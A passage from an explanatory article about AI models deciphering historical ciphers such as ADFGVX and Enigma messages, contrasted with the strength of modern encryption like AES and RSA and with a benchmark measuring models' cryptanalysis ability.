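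On his website, Tomokiyo called 2026 "a turning point for codebreaking of historical ciphers", and he told AFP that people had used AI to solve most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September. As recently as 11 February, he had noted on his blog that AI failed at a simple puzzle from a Japanese television series. The solver had to factor a 36-digit number into powers of primes and turn the exponents into letters, which spelled ENIGMA.

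He has "mixed feelings" about the new solutions because AI seems to have found them so easily. A fellow codebreaker told him, "I feel useless." Tomokiyo expects some hard problems to last for years because AI has less relevant material to draw on for them. The Sevastopol message fits this pattern, since the material used to solve it had existed since 1919.

### Why this says little about modern encryption

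Anyone with the right key can read a message in any cipher, however strong, so reading the Sevastopol message with a recorded keyword did not reveal a new weakness in ADFGVX.

For MVUEH and the letter to Marmont, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra had to recover the keys. Even so, old ciphers have weaknesses that modern ones do not. Lasry's program, for example, could approach the column order of an ADFGVX message step by step. The Enigma never turns a letter into itself, which let Leffer and the model rule out many positions for the crib, according to IT之家.

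Designers of modern ciphers try to give codebreakers no such help. In AES, the standard cipher for protecting stored files and internet traffic, decrypting with a key that has one wrong bit produces output as meaningless as any other wrong key would. A crib does not help much either, because designers assume that an attacker may already know large amounts of plaintext.

AES-128 has about 3 × 10^38 possible keys, far fewer than ADFGVX, yet nobody has found a practical way to recover a key from properly used AES.

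Public-key encryption, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open connection, depends on hard mathematical problems, such as factoring large numbers in the case of the widely used RSA system. According to Cryptiana, a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break RSA, and experts think one might exist in the 2030s. The known quantum attack on AES is much weaker, and longer keys can compensate for it. Spies may already be collecting encrypted material to read later, which is why the American standards agency NIST published replacements for the vulnerable systems in 2024.

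AI may also threaten modern encryption, but the evidence for that comes from work other than this decipherment. FAI's *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026), a commentary from an American think tank published eight days before prinz's post, starts from AI's advances in mathematics, such as a disproof of the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions by Anthropic's model Claude Fable. Those advances are a more relevant reason for concern than the decipherment, since a new mathematical method could make the problems behind public-key encryption easier to solve. Willison mentions that Anthropic had used Claude to discover cryptographic weaknesses in the summer of 2026, spending $100,000 on the model's output.

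CryptanalysisBench directly tests models' ability to break cryptographic designs. Schneier (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, quotes the abstract of the paper that introduces this set of 191 tasks, which are based mainly on designs from four NIST competitions. Five leading models broke between 65% and 86% of the designs for which practical attacks were already known, and between 6 and 12 full-strength designs for which none was. These results bear on modern cryptography in a way that the 1918 message does not, although a design submitted to a competition is not necessarily in use. The benchmark puts systems that are in use in a separate challenge set.
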